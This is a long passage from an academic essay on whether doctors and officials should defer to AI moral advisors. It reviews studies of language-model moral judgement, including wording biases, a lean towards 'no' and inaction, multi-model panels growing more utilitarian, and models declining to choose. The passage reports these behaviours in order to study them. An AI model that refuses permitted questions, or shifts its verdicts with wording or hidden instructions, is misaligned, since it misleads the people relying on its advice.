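He regards empirical deference as generally harmless, derivative deference as somewhat troubling and foundational deference as the worst. An artificial moral advisor that starts from the user's values is supposed to involve only the first two. But Elster (2023), in *Policy-Development and Deference to Moral Experts*, gives reasons to doubt that anyone can separate derivative from foundational deference. Elster considers politicians who ask ethicists only what follows from values they already hold. Norway's biotechnology act lists human dignity, human rights, personal integrity and non-discrimination, and nobody could derive a rule on stem cells from that list without much further moral argument. The values are vague, they conflict, and thinking about a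 case may lead someone to revise them. If Ana's doctor values both saving lives and loyalty, an advisor that ranks one above the other has added a judgement the doctor never supplied.

Moral deference may be wrong because moral experts are hard to identify, as Viehoff argued. Howell doubts that this fully explains the problem. Suppose a man loses his moral beliefs through amnesia and discovers that he used to think abortion wrong. Even if he has no special reason to suspect his former self of incompetence or manipulation, it would be odd for him to readopt the belief because he once held it, though he might readopt a belief about his wife's name for that reason.

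Alison Hills has a different explanation. She thinks a reliable source can give people moral knowledge but not moral understanding, which she considers a set of abilities. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation and give one in their own words. They can also draw the conclusion from the reason, identify the reason for the conclusion, and do both in similar cases.

A real case shows why the last ability matters. *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations* (Byrnes and Robinson, 2025) describes a 17-year-old, HIV-positive since birth, who began to refuse his antiretroviral drugs. He clearly understood his situation. The nurses were distressed at the thought of either letting him stop or forcing him to continue. The hospital's ethicist told them that staff may sometimes force a life-saving drug on a distressed patient, especially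 if a single dose is enough. But this patient would need the drugs twice a day indefinitely, and they could do him lasting good only if he cooperated.

Partly understanding the reason for a verdict can lead to a worse decision than taking a correct verdict on trust. A nurse who had heard only "respect his refusal" might apply that to Ben and be right. If she had understood the ethicist's reason, she would notice that it doesn't cover Ben, because a surgeon would have to override him only once. Ben's refusal needs a different defence, that he is a competent adult and the body is his. A nurse who remembered the ethicist's reason but didn't see that Ben needed a different one might conclude that the surgeon could force him.

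Howell agrees that understanding matters but thinks that people can have it and still lack something. He imagines Sam, an ethicist who can defend two rival moral theories equally well. Sam asks the app which theory is true and concludes from its answer that he should take a healthy man's organs to save five people. If the app is right, Sam can explain his conclusion as well as anyone, but he still lacks something. Ursula can't explain much and leaves theory to others, but she reliably does the right thing, has the right feelings about it, and would be welcome on most wards.

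Howell thinks the difference is one of character. A virtue connects a person's beliefs to her feelings, motives and habits, and an answer from an app comes without these connections. Someone who learns from an app that suffering is bad may believe it and remain unmoved. Landes and colleagues report an argument by the philosopher Iskra Fileva that each person owes it to the community to use their own moral judgement, because people discover moral errors only by checking one another. Such checking would matter a great deal if every hospital in a country bought the same system.

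Howell criticises the person who defers, not the act of deferring. He says people should often defer, especially when the matter is urgent or their own judgement is poor. He also thinks people can defer without losing their autonomy, since they can freely choose whom to ask and whether to act on the answer. This raises some doubt about Lara's case against the value-based advisor, which depends on autonomy. But Lara has a more demanding kind of autonomy in mind, in which people identify with a decision after reflecting on it.

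### Who bears the risk of a refusal to defer

A wronged patient takes little comfort in knowing that the doctor worked everything out for herself. David Enoch's *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) argues on similar grounds that if I can lower the risk of wronging people by relying on someone whose moral judgement is better than mine, I have a reason to do so, just as I have a reason to rely on a pharmacist about a dangerous dose. If I refuse because I want to understand for myself, I put other people at greater risk for the sake of my own moral achievement.

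If the familiar figures of 90% accuracy for the machine and 70% for the doctor held for moral questions in cases like Ana's, a doctor who relied on her own judgment would be three times as likely to wrong somebody. Ana and the two waiting patients would bear that risk, and none of them agreed to bear it for the sake of the doctor's character. Howell's point about virtue is compatible with this, because he never claimed that the value of working things out for oneself outweighs the danger of acting wrongly.

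The argument has much less force against Ben. If he makes up his own mind and chooses badly, he loses the years himself, so his independence doesn't harm anyone else. His surgeon could still wrong him, and Enoch's reasoning does apply to her. But it is already fairly settled in medical ethics that she should not operate on a competent patient who has refused, and if a system told her to go ahead, she would have a reason to doubt the system.

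Even in Ana's case, the severity of a wrong matters as well as its probability. Suppose the system recommends the transfer and is 80% likely to be right. Let each waiting patient suffer one unit of wrong if the staff mistakenly leave Ana where she is, and let Ana suffer *k* units if they mistakenly move her. The expected wrong of moving her is then 0.2*k*. The expected wrong of leaving her is 0.8 if we count one waiting patient, or 1.6 if we count both. Following the system therefore leads to less expected wrong if *k* is below 4 when we count one patient, or below 8 when we count both.

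Someone who believes that a mistaken transfer would be a wrongful killing may put *k* far above both 4 and 8. The choice between those two figures depends on whether complaints from different people may be added together, which is part of what Ana disputes. Even if the staff accept every step of Enoch's argument, they must answer some of the moral question before they know whether deferring to the system would reduce the risk.

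They would also need grounds for the 80%. According to Elster, Enoch suggests testing advisers on questions one has already thought through and trusting those who reached the same conclusions. This resembles the test Viehoff allows for emergencies. Under such a test, doctors with opposing moral views would again end up trusting different systems.

### Lange's rule for withholding deference

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers deference to AI on any subject. He argues that some systems could count as *artificial epistemic authorities* because they are much better placed than their users to find the truth in some field. *AI preemptionism* is the view that a user should let such a system's output replace her own reasons for or against a claim. The view's appeal comes from the track-record argument.

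Lange raises three objections familiar from debates about human experts and thinks that AI makes each one worse. First, an authority may not have considered everything the user knows, and users may wrongly assume that a system with an impressive record has done so. Second, people can become trapped in a community that trusts a bad authority. Lange says that human experts give themselves away by hesitating or contradicting themselves, whereas a system can shape what its users see without showing such signs. This is truer of a system that gives only a score than of a chatbot, which may hedge and can visibly contradict itself. Third, a person who gives up her own reasons may receive none in return. For example, a doctor who accepts an unexplained diagnosis and stops thinking about the symptoms has no reason to believe the diagnosis except its source.

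Lange's alternative, the *total evidence view*, treats the AI's output as a contributory reason, one to be weighed with others. Under his detailed rule, the user should defer to the AI unless at least one of four conditions holds, in which case the user should withhold or revisit deference. Lange does not discuss rights, but we can ask whether an asserted right would meet any of these conditions.

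| Condition | When it applies | Whether an asserted right meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain mismatch | The claim lies outside the system's validated field | Yes, if the system has proved itself only on survival and the claim is that the staff may move Ana |
| Undermined reliability | Evidence suggests systematic bias or recurring errors | One objection would rarely be enough, but a pattern of similar ones might be |
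| Conflicting authority | A comparably reliable person or system disagrees | Ben may qualify on what disability would mean to him, and an ethics committee might on Ana's right |
| Novel evidence | The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider | Yes, if Ana reports a promise missing from the records; no, if the designers already gave her right a weight |

Domain mismatch is the condition that fits best, but it applies whether or not Ana objects. A survival model has no track record of judging what the staff are permitted to do to her. Her objection may only remind them of this.

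The condition protects Ana less against a system that claims moral expertise. Byrnes and Robinson describe proposals to train programs on medical cases that a consensus of clinical ethicists has labelled as permissible or problematic. The developers of such a program could say that Ana's case falls within the field in which it was validated, and that her right is not new evidence because the ethicists had considered rights like hers. If the staff accepted this and no comparable authority disagreed, Lange's rule would require them to defer, even though Ana disputes the ethicists' consensus itself.

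A right can also matter when none of the four conditions applies. Suppose Ben refuses surgery even though he accepts that it would give him the most expected life-years. The surgeon should accept that estimate too, but she still may not operate without his consent. His refusal is not evidence against the estimate, but it does count against the claim that she may operate, and a system that gave its output before he refused could not have taken the refusal into account. Anyone who applies Lange's rule therefore has to say which claim they are deferring on, because a screen that reads "surgery recommended" leaves that unclear.

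The rule is also closer to preemption than Lange's description suggests. If a doctor has only a hunch, and the system has already accounted for whatever prompted it, both the rule and preemption require her to defer. Raz also let people depart from a rule in clear cases. Lange adds a continuing responsibility to look for exceptions, which he thinks would keep experts in practice and give human oversight a purpose besides accountability. He believes that few current systems meet his standard for an authority, though some narrow medical-imaging tools come close.

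### Permission to depart from the advice

Byrnes and Robinson present the main difficulty for the middle position as a dilemma about AI programs that would do the work of a hospital ethicist. If staff may disregard a recommendation, they will follow it only when it matches their inclinations, so there is little point in asking. They asked because they were unsure, which makes their inclinations a poor guide to whether the recommendation is right. But if staff must follow every recommendation, nobody can stop a mistaken one from taking effect.

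Contrary to the first half of the dilemma, advice can affect what staff do even when they are free to reject it. A nurse who leans slightly towards leaving Ana in her bed, for example, might change her mind because of the advice. Advice is useless only for people who would never let it change their minds, and experiments are needed to find out how many of the staff are like that.

To change her mind for a good reason, though, she needs to know the reasons for the recommendation, and Byrnes and Robinson doubt that these programs could provide them. Some designs could show how much weight the program gave to autonomy and to health, but not why. Byrnes and Robinson compare this to explaining a football result by saying that the winners scored more points. In the case of the 17-year-old, the nurses would have learned that autonomy outweighed health, but nothing about single doses and lifelong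 treatment.

That criticism is convincing for a program that returns a verdict and some weights. A language model can also write out an argument, and the nurses can assess it without knowing whether it describes how the model reached its answer. Landes and colleagues describe a scientist whose coworker always jokes that her statistics are wrong. One day the joke makes her think back, and she finds a real mistake. Similarly, if a model wrote that the treatment could work only with the boy's cooperation, the nurses could check that for themselves. They could also be persuaded by a fluent argument that was wrong.

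Elster builds on this difference: a politician can follow an expert's argument because she has tested it and found it sound, or she can accept only the conclusion because of who gave it. Peter Singer had defended expert ethics commissions by arguing that elected leaders remain free to reject their advice. Elster replies that this freedom may be limited in practice. If the argument is too complex for the politician to assess, and she believes the experts are more likely than she is to be right, her own concern to decide correctly commits her to deferring, at least to some degree. Whether an argument is too complex also depends on the time available. A doctor with fifteen minutes to decide about a bed may be unable to assess an argument she could have mastered in a week.

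For public policy, Elster proposes that officials rely only on moral arguments that citizens can understand, even if some citizens reject them. A hospital that followed this principle would have to justify its bed policy with a reason Ana can understand and contest, such as "two people can live if one gives up the bed". It couldn't justify the policy by saying that a reliable system had endorsed it. Elster still allows deference on technical questions. Politicians may trust engineers about the chance that a bridge will collapse, but they must decide for themselves how to weigh that chance against the benefit to commuters. The survival estimates in Ana's case are like the engineers' estimate.

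The middle position can use the same division. Staff would depart from a survival estimate only for the kinds of reasons Lange lists, because departing freely would lose the benefit of the system's accuracy. They would follow a moral recommendation only if they found the argument for it sound. The position therefore comes close to accepting the system's authority over facts. It also gives up whatever reliability the system has on moral questions when the staff can't follow its argument, and Elster admits that excluding arguments people can't understand has a drawback of this kind. Enoch could object that if a system really were better at deciding cases like Ana's, some patients would be wronged because the staff insisted on understanding the answer. A defender of the middle position must accept that or argue that nobody could have known the system was better.

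A hospital might try to recover some of the lost reliability by requiring staff to write down a reason and get a colleague to agree before departing from the AI's recommendation, which would make careless departures rarer. But the stricter the conditions, the more the recommendation resembles an order, even if it is the hospital and not the AI that imposes it. If staff had to persuade a committee that meets on Thursdays, their permission to depart would not help a patient who may lose her bed on Monday.

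A hospital could let staff depart freely from the AI's recommendation when doing so protects a patient who objects, and require a strong reason in all other cases. Respecting Ben's refusal harms no one else, so his surgeon should need no one's approval to do it. But in Ana's case, each such departure leaves two people without a bed, and they could reasonably ask why her objection counted for more than theirs.

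## How AI systems weigh benefit against rights

Deferring to a machine's moral verdicts makes sense only if the machine judges conflicts like Ana's well. The system in her hospital adds up life-years, as it was designed to, and doesn't judge such conflicts. But a doctor could describe the case to a language model, a program such as ChatGPT or Claude that answers in ordinary prose, and ask whether the staff may move her. Researchers have asked language models many such questions. The results show what the models tend to answer and how much the answers vary, but finding out whether the answers are right is much harder.

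### Total benefit or the individual's claim

*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* gave 52 models dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. It scored how much each feature of a group affected its chance of being spared, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (decided every case). Group size scored about 0.7 for most models in OpenAI's GPT-4o family, close to the human figure. It scored about 1.0 for a smaller model, o1-mini, which nearly always saved the larger group. The GPT-4o models gave less weight to youth than people did (0.2 against 0.5), so a model can prefer to save more people without strongly preferring to save more years of life.

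*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on 20 dilemmas that set benefit against a moral rule, including cases of sacrifice, redistribution and assisted dying. The models rated how acceptable each option was. Every model leaned strongly towards the greater benefit in some dilemmas and strongly towards the rule in others, so calling any of them simply utilitarian or a defender of rights would be misleading. The models mostly leaned towards benefit in the same dilemmas, but Gemini 3 Flash consistently ordered the dilemmas differently.

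*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* includes dilemmas about intensive care and ventilators, which are closer to the situation on Ana's ward. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet often avoided options that would directly harm a person. Sometimes a model replied that, as an AI, it had no moral preferences. The researchers then told it to choose anyway, because they needed an answer to compare with people's answers. A hospital might prefer a model that declines to choose.

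A hospital might also hope to correct one model's mistakes by having several discuss a case. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested such discussions with GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3 and three models from the Qwen family. Each model first rated alone, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it was to break a moral norm for a greater benefit. Then two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds and tried to agree.

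When the dilemma involved direct harm, such as pushing one person to his death to save five, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as high in groups. Ratings did not change significantly when the harm was indirect, such as flipping a switch. GPT-4.1 shifted significantly only in groups of three.

The copies had no new facts about the case, so the discussion itself must have caused the shift. Human groups shift in the same direction, apparently because they become more sensitive to consequences. It is less clear why the models shift. On a separate questionnaire, five of the six models' answers became more favorable to harming one person to benefit others. Keshmirian and colleagues also report that groups were more impartial between people when the models' results were pooled, but their figures for individual models show no significant increase and three significant decreases.

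If disconnecting Ana counts as direct harm, a panel of copies might approve it more readily than one copy would. The discussion might have corrected excessive caution or introduced a new mistake. Either way, a hospital that tested only one copy would not know how the panel would behave.

### When the wording changes the answer

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares models with people in four studies. The first used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. In nine of the dilemmas, self-interest conflicted with the common good, and the models were more altruistic than the people. In the other 13, which were moral dilemmas, the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o,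 Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1.

The models' preference for inaction also affected their answers to questions about helping others. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required them to act. The models chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

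Dolan reports that the models preferred inaction whether or not acting would break a moral rule, so respect for rights can't explain the pattern. A defender of rights might still welcome this preference, since many rights forbid people to do things to others, but it would protect Ana only while leaving her in the bed counted as doing nothing. If the hospital had already scheduled her transfer, doing nothing would mean letting it go ahead.

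In the second study, with 474 participants, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas so that "yes" and "no" swapped meanings. Most models leaned towards "no" and therefore changed their advice when the wording changed. The third study, with 491 participants, found the same thing in everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit. According to 404 Media, the average gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the four models.

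The fourth study looked for the cause by comparing versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained to be a good chatbot had both biases, but the version without that training and one trained on data from psychology experiments had neither. Companies train chatbots partly on people's opinions of their answers, and someone who sees one answer at a time can't tell that the model would have contradicted it if the question had been worded differently.

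Other researchers found similar problems. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that replacing neutral A/B options with "yes" and "no" in English questions increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, showed that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter a model's moral choice. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral preferences did not hold.

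Huang's 1.35 million trials show that newer models still have the problem, though its causes differ between models. If a doctor asks, "Do you oppose moving Ana?" and the model answers "yes", that answer may reflect opposition to the transfer, but it may also reflect a bias towards the word "yes", the option printed first, or whichever answer affirms the question. Huang varied these features separately and measured each effect on a scale where 1 is the largest possible.

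With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a total bias of 0.91, of which 0.70 came from the words and 0.21 from their position. GPT-5.6 Luna looked almost unbiased on ordinary yes/no questions. But when Huang labelled the options A and B, it favoured the answer that affirmed the question by 0.42, a bias that an audit using only yes/no questions would have missed.

Letting a model reason before it answered often reduced its bias. Sonnet 4.5's total bias fell by 0.70, and Claude Opus 5 had only small biases at its maximum reasoning setting. Wording mattered most when a model was nearly undecided about a dilemma, and hardly at all when it leaned strongly one way. This is a problem for difficult cases, because doctors are most likely to ask for advice when the considerations seem evenly balanced.

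Huang found that letting models state their decisions in their own words was a partial remedy. The models chose one option in 97.5% of 23,035 answers. Two other models classified these answers and agreed on 99.3% of them. The decisions also matched the models' ratings fairly well, with a median correlation of 0.87. So these models have leanings that a good test can detect, even when one-word answers don't show them.

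### Conflicts over human rights

Few of these dilemmas mention rights. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) built a test around the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They used GPT-4.1 to generate 144 scenarios in which a government limits a right for a competing purpose, such as public safety or economic stability, then translated these into seven more languages, for a total of 1,152 scenarios. They scored the responses of eleven models from 1 (strongly rejecting the government's action) to 5 (strongly endorsing it).

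The models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights, such as education, more readily than limits on civil and political rights, such as a fair trial. They also accepted more limits during a natural disaster than in normal times. Neither pattern is clearly a mistake, since many people also think an emergency can justify restrictions.

The effect of language is much harder to defend, because a patient's rights don't depend on the language in which a doctor types the question. GPT-3.5 averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi on the same scenarios, and most models endorsed restrictions more in Chinese and Hindi than in English. Translation could explain some of the difference, although the researchers translated the scenarios back into English and found that the meaning had mostly survived.

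Instructions had an even larger effect. Samway and colleagues told each model to be a staunch defender of either individual rights or government authority. In English, the average score differed by 3.10 points between the two instructions, where the largest possible difference was 4. Gemma 3 averaged 2.27 with no instruction, but nearly 5 when told to defend authority. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 2.4 with the same instruction.

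A company that sells a moral adviser to hospitals could write such an instruction without the doctors seeing it. A model that resists instructions would reduce this risk but leave more influence with its developer. Resistance also doesn't show that the model's original view was right.

The format of the answers mattered here too. Four people rated 20 of the scenarios, and none of the eleven models differed significantly from them when giving only a number. When the models wrote a paragraph, nine differed significantly, mostly by endorsing restrictions more. This complicates Huang's remedy, because written answers may reveal a model's leaning without bringing it closer to people's views. The scoring was also rough, since GPT-4.1 converted the paragraphs into numbers, and when two people scored a sample of 100, they gave exactly the same score only 56% of the time.

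Even this test doesn't closely match the case of the two patients. It omits Article 3 of the Declaration, which covers life and security of person and is the most relevant to Ana and Ben. A government that restricts everyone's movement is also quite different from a doctor who removes one patient from a bed to save two others.

### Advice that people rate highly

Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, asked people to judge advice from GPT-4o and from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' letters in the New York Times column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

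Other comparisons found a smaller advantage or none. Scientific American covered a second study that found no significant difference between a model's advice and Appiah's. Knowledge at Wharton reports that 46% of readers who didn't know which answer came from the AI did not prefer the AI's answer, close to an even split.

People may prefer an AI's moral evaluations because of how they are written, which is one reason for caution. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by people, without telling them which were which. The raters generally preferred GPT-4's. But the human answers came from undergraduates, and a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to style. To reduce the influence of style,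 *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a model for its own.

Matching the style doesn't remove the problem Viehoff raised. People recognise moral expertise by their own moral views, so the same advice could score well with one group of readers and badly with another. High ratings are still useful, since people may learn more from advice they find clear and thoughtful. However, the ratings come from people who only read about Ana's case and would not have to leave the bed themselves if the advice were followed.

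### Measuring reliability without an answer key

None of these studies could mark the models' answers as right or wrong, because there is no agreed list of correct answers about contested rights. Agreement with most people shows that a model is representative, which might matter to a hospital that wants a rule its community would accept. But one purpose of rights is to protect people from majorities. Having models grade one another doesn't solve the problem either. In *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, Kim and Ahn (2026) built an adviser from several language models and ran each of four versions 500 times. The system's own models scored the advice, and Kim and Ahn state that the scores don't establish normative validity.

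Contradictions are more informative, because they put an upper limit on a model's accuracy even when nobody knows the right answers. Suppose a doctor asks a model whether moving Ana is permissible and gets the answer "no", then asks whether it is wrong and gets "no" again. One of those answers must be mistaken. More generally, if reversing the wording shifts a model's verdicts by *d*, at most 1 − *d*/2 of its answers across both wordings can be right. This assumes that each dilemma has a right answer and that the two questions are opposites.

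The table applies the formula to the results from Cheung and colleagues' everyday dilemmas and from Huang's tests.

| Who answered | Shift when the wording is reversed | Most answers that could be right |
|---|---|---|
| People, everyday dilemmas | 4.6 points | 98% |
| Four models, everyday dilemmas | 9.8 to 33.7 points | 95% to 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, yes/no options | 91 points | 55% |
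| GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning, yes/no options | 8 points | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning, A/B options | 42 points | 79% |

The machine in the track-record argument was right 90% of the time. A model with a shift above 20 points can't be that accurate, but a small shift doesn't show that a model is accurate. A program that always gave the same recommendation, whether to move the patient or to leave her, would show no shift at all.

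A developer could also change details of a case and see whether the recommendation changes when it should. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials on nine models, varying protected attributes of the people in four kinds of dilemma, and found significant biases in every model. A developer can run tests like this without a correct answer for each case, but only if people agree about which details are irrelevant. Most people would agree that Ana's race is irrelevant to whether she keeps the bed, but they would disagree about her age, as the dispute over the UK's liver score shows.

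Other details should change the answer. If another hospital can take both waiting patients, a model that still recommends moving Ana has failed on a point that everyone in the dispute accepts. So has a model that can't distinguish Ben from an unconscious patient who never refused anything. Developers could add cases on which almost everyone agrees, such as secretly killing a healthy patient for his organs. Failing these would disqualify a model, but passing them would be only weak evidence that it judges Ana's case well.

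For contested cases, evaluators could ask people on each side whether the model's answer presented their argument fairly and included anything they had missed. A model that did well on this test would be a useful adviser to both the nurse who thinks withdrawing treatment is killing and the doctor who thinks it is ending help. They would still have no shared reason to accept its verdict, because the test doesn't measure whether the verdict is right.

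### What developers tell their models to do

Developers also publish instructions for how their models should behave. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 covers conflicts like Ben's fairly directly. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, the constitution tells Claude to weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally to favour autonomy. The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec similarly say a model should push back when a request seems to conflict with the user's own interests, but respect the user's final decision.

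Both documents limit how far a model may act on its own moral views, and neither company claims that its model's moral judgement entitles it to direct anyone. Anthropic allows Claude to reach unusual moral conclusions in discussion but wants it to behave conventionally by default. It also wants Claude to doubt any reasoning that seriously conflicts with values most people share. OpenAI's document forbids models from adopting goals of their own, including enforcing morality.

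Anthropic's constitution also contains a few hard constraints, such as never helping to create biological weapons. These restrict Claude's own actions and don't require it to minimise such acts by others, so they resemble Nozick's side constraints. They cover catastrophic acts, so they don't settle who gets a hospital bed in Ana's case. Respect for a user's choices doesn't settle it either, because the doctor is the user and three patients have conflicting interests. Shared values also don't settle it when medical bodies disagree about withdrawing treatment.

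Written instructions don't show what a model will do. Claude Sonnet 4's resistance to the government-authority instruction fits Anthropic's aims, but Samway and colleagues tested that model in 2025, before Anthropic published this constitution. In Huang's later tests, Claude Sonnet 5 favoured whichever answer affirmed the question, by 0.26 in one setting and 0.32 in another, although neither document contains an instruction to do so. To find out whether Claude respects refusals like Ben's, researchers would need to give it many such cases in different wordings and compare its answers with the constitution.

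## Whether people treat recommendations as advice

The view that AI systems should advise people but never direct them assumes that doctors, judges and officials can weigh a recommendation without deferring to it. Psychologists have tested this assumption by giving people moral advice under different labels and measuring how much their answers change. Courts, police forces and insurers provide a harder test because their staff work to deadlines and targets, and their decisions affect real people.

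### Distrust that does little to reduce influence

People trust moral advice less when they think it comes from a machine. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 people in total. In one of them, 1,008 people in the UK read dilemmas in which killing one person would save several, gave their own answers, and then read advice that supposedly came from a human expert or an AI system. Both advisers gave the same justifications, yet participants trusted the AI less, were less willing to rely on it for other issues, and would blame someone more for following it. The gap in trust was small, at 0.12 on a standardised scale, and 0.29 in a second study of 1,030 people.

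The content of the advice also affected trust. Some advisers appealed to the greater good, while others said that killing is wrong even when it has good consequences. Participants trusted the greater-good advisers less, even after Myers and Everett controlled for how much each participant agreed with the advice. In one dilemma, fairly close to Ana's, someone must decide after an explosion on a submarine whether to divert oxygen from one unconscious person to a level with more people on it. Participants leaned towards diverting it, by 1.27 on a scale from −3 to 3. So a system that recommended Ana's transfer might lose some of a doctor's trust even if the doctor had already reached the same conclusion.

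People also saw good advice from an AI as more of a fluke than good advice from a human. The more they agreed with a human adviser, the more they expected to agree with that adviser in future, but agreeing with an AI did not raise their expectations in the same way.

Distrust of AI seems to do little to stop people from relying too heavily on its advice. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), 6,896 people in 12 countries generally trusted human advisers more than AI, particularly when the advice appealed to the greater good. They still moved their judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it appealed to duties or rules (*deontological* advice).

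Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found the same separation between trust and influence in everyday dilemmas. In one, a man has agreed to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds he could get $300 online. GPT-4o wrote four sentences of advice for each side. The researchers told some of their 189 participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and told the rest it came from Frederick Shields, a man with a PhD in philosophy. Participants rated Shields more reliable than ChatGPT (57.6 versus 51.1 out of 100), but attributing the advice to him did not make it significantly more persuasive. Under either label, people who read selfish advice ended up 13 to 15 points closer to the selfish option, on a 100-point scale, than people who read altruistic advice.

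That comparison is imprecise because there were so few participants. The two labels differed in influence by about 2 points, with a margin of error of roughly 11 points. *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), a doctoral dissertation from the University of Regensburg, is a stronger test, with 1,168 participants, most of them students. Each faced nine dilemmas. A control group received no advice, while the others received greater-good or rule-based advice at random and were told either that all of it came from an AI or that all of it came from a moral expert. Rule-based advice multiplied the odds of a rule-based choice by 1.75 when it came from the AI and by 1.78 when it came from the expert. In a typical dilemma, that would raise the share of rule-based choices from about 42% to 56%. Greater-good advice had no detectable effect from either source.

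However, Wolff's participants chose the recommended option only slightly more than half the time, about 55% with the AI and 54% with the expert. Because the recommendation was chosen at random, they would have matched it about half the time without reading it. These figures are what we would expect if the advice determined roughly one decision in ten and people made the rest themselves.

In three further studies, Wolff again found no meaningful difference between AI and human advisers. When an AI and a human gave conflicting advice, participants chose which to follow based on its content and how helpful they found it. Participants who had already decided often changed their choice when advised against it. In the dilemmas about sacrificing someone, those who had first chosen the greater good changed most often. It might therefore be easier to talk a doctor out of moving Ana than to talk a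 doctor into it.

That asymmetry may not hold for every kind of advice. In a second study by Landes and colleagues, advice to act selfishly influenced people more than advice to keep a promise or help someone, although most people regard selfishness as the less respectable choice. This may be partly because participants already leaned towards altruism, so altruistic advice had less room to move them. The same explanation doesn't fit Wolff's result, because his participants were fairly evenly split without advice, and greater-good advice could have moved many of them.

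### Whether reasons do the persuading

Landes and colleagues designed their second and third studies to test whether people change their answers because the reasons convince them or because they defer to the machine.

In the second study, 490 people first asked a chatbot called AdviceAI their own questions. For half of them, the researchers had instructed it to give useless advice. For example, it told a participant whose teammates weren't doing their share to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and keep at least three varieties of potted plants. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the quality of the good version at 38 and the bad version at −33. Everyone then read sensible advice, supposedly from the same chatbot, on a dilemma they had already answered. Selfish advice moved people about 18 points towards the selfish option, with no detectable difference between the two groups, although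 the bad version's track record should have made its users cautious. The effect may be smaller for other dilemmas, because the researchers picked ones where the advice had worked in their earlier study.

The third study, with 663 people, used only the good chatbot and only selfish advice, and varied what followed the recommendation.

| What followed the recommendation | Example | Average move towards the advice |
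|---|---|---|
| Good reasons | The extra $100 could pay for education or a future upgrade | About 10 points |
| No reasons, only a neutral summary of the dilemma | The uncle offered $200, then a chance to sell for $300 came up | 7 points |
| Absurd reasons | Laptops become sentient and feel underappreciated at $200 | 7 points away from it |

The difference between good reasons and none was not statistically significant. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice looks good enough and, if nothing seems badly wrong, accept it because the AI gave it. They cite an independent 2026 experiment by Krügel and colleagues, who also found that adding a short justification to ChatGPT's advice did not make it more persuasive.

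Good reasons may still have a small effect that the study missed, since it was too small to detect a gap of less than about 8 or 9 points in people's final answers. The laptop dilemma is also so simple that most people could work out the reasons themselves. A recommendation without reasons might have prompted them to think again about the extra $100, in which case they were not purely deferring to it. The experiment also did not test advice that gives people new information. In Ana's case, for instance, the doctor could learn from a good argument that another hospital has a free bed.

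*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) found that reasons made a large difference. The team, at a neuroscience laboratory run by the Russian bank Sberbank, adapted Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people went along with a group that gave obviously wrong answers. They divided 165 people into four groups. One answered 18 moral dilemmas alone. Another joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same scripted answers. The remaining two heard a synthetic voice they believed was an AI, and in one of these the voice added a sentence or two of moral argument. In 12 of the dilemmas, the actors and the voice gave answers that went against common moral norms.

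The AI that gave reasons influenced people more than the AI that gave only answers, by 0.80 standard deviations, which psychologists consider a large effect. Its influence was not significantly different from the six actors', but with only about 40 people in each group, the study could have missed a real difference. People often went along with the actors only in public, whereas those who agreed with the AI apparently meant it. In the group with actors, 56% of the answers people gave aloud differed from the ones they wrote down privately, compared with 2.6% in the group whose AI gave reasons.

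The description of the measure casts some doubt on these results. Venerina and colleagues scored how far each person's answers were from a set of predicted answers and counted a smaller distance as more conformity. They say the predictions came from the group that answered alone. But the scripted answers were meant to oppose that group's answers, so staying close to the predictions should count as resistance. The scores measure conformity only if the predictions were the scripted answers instead.

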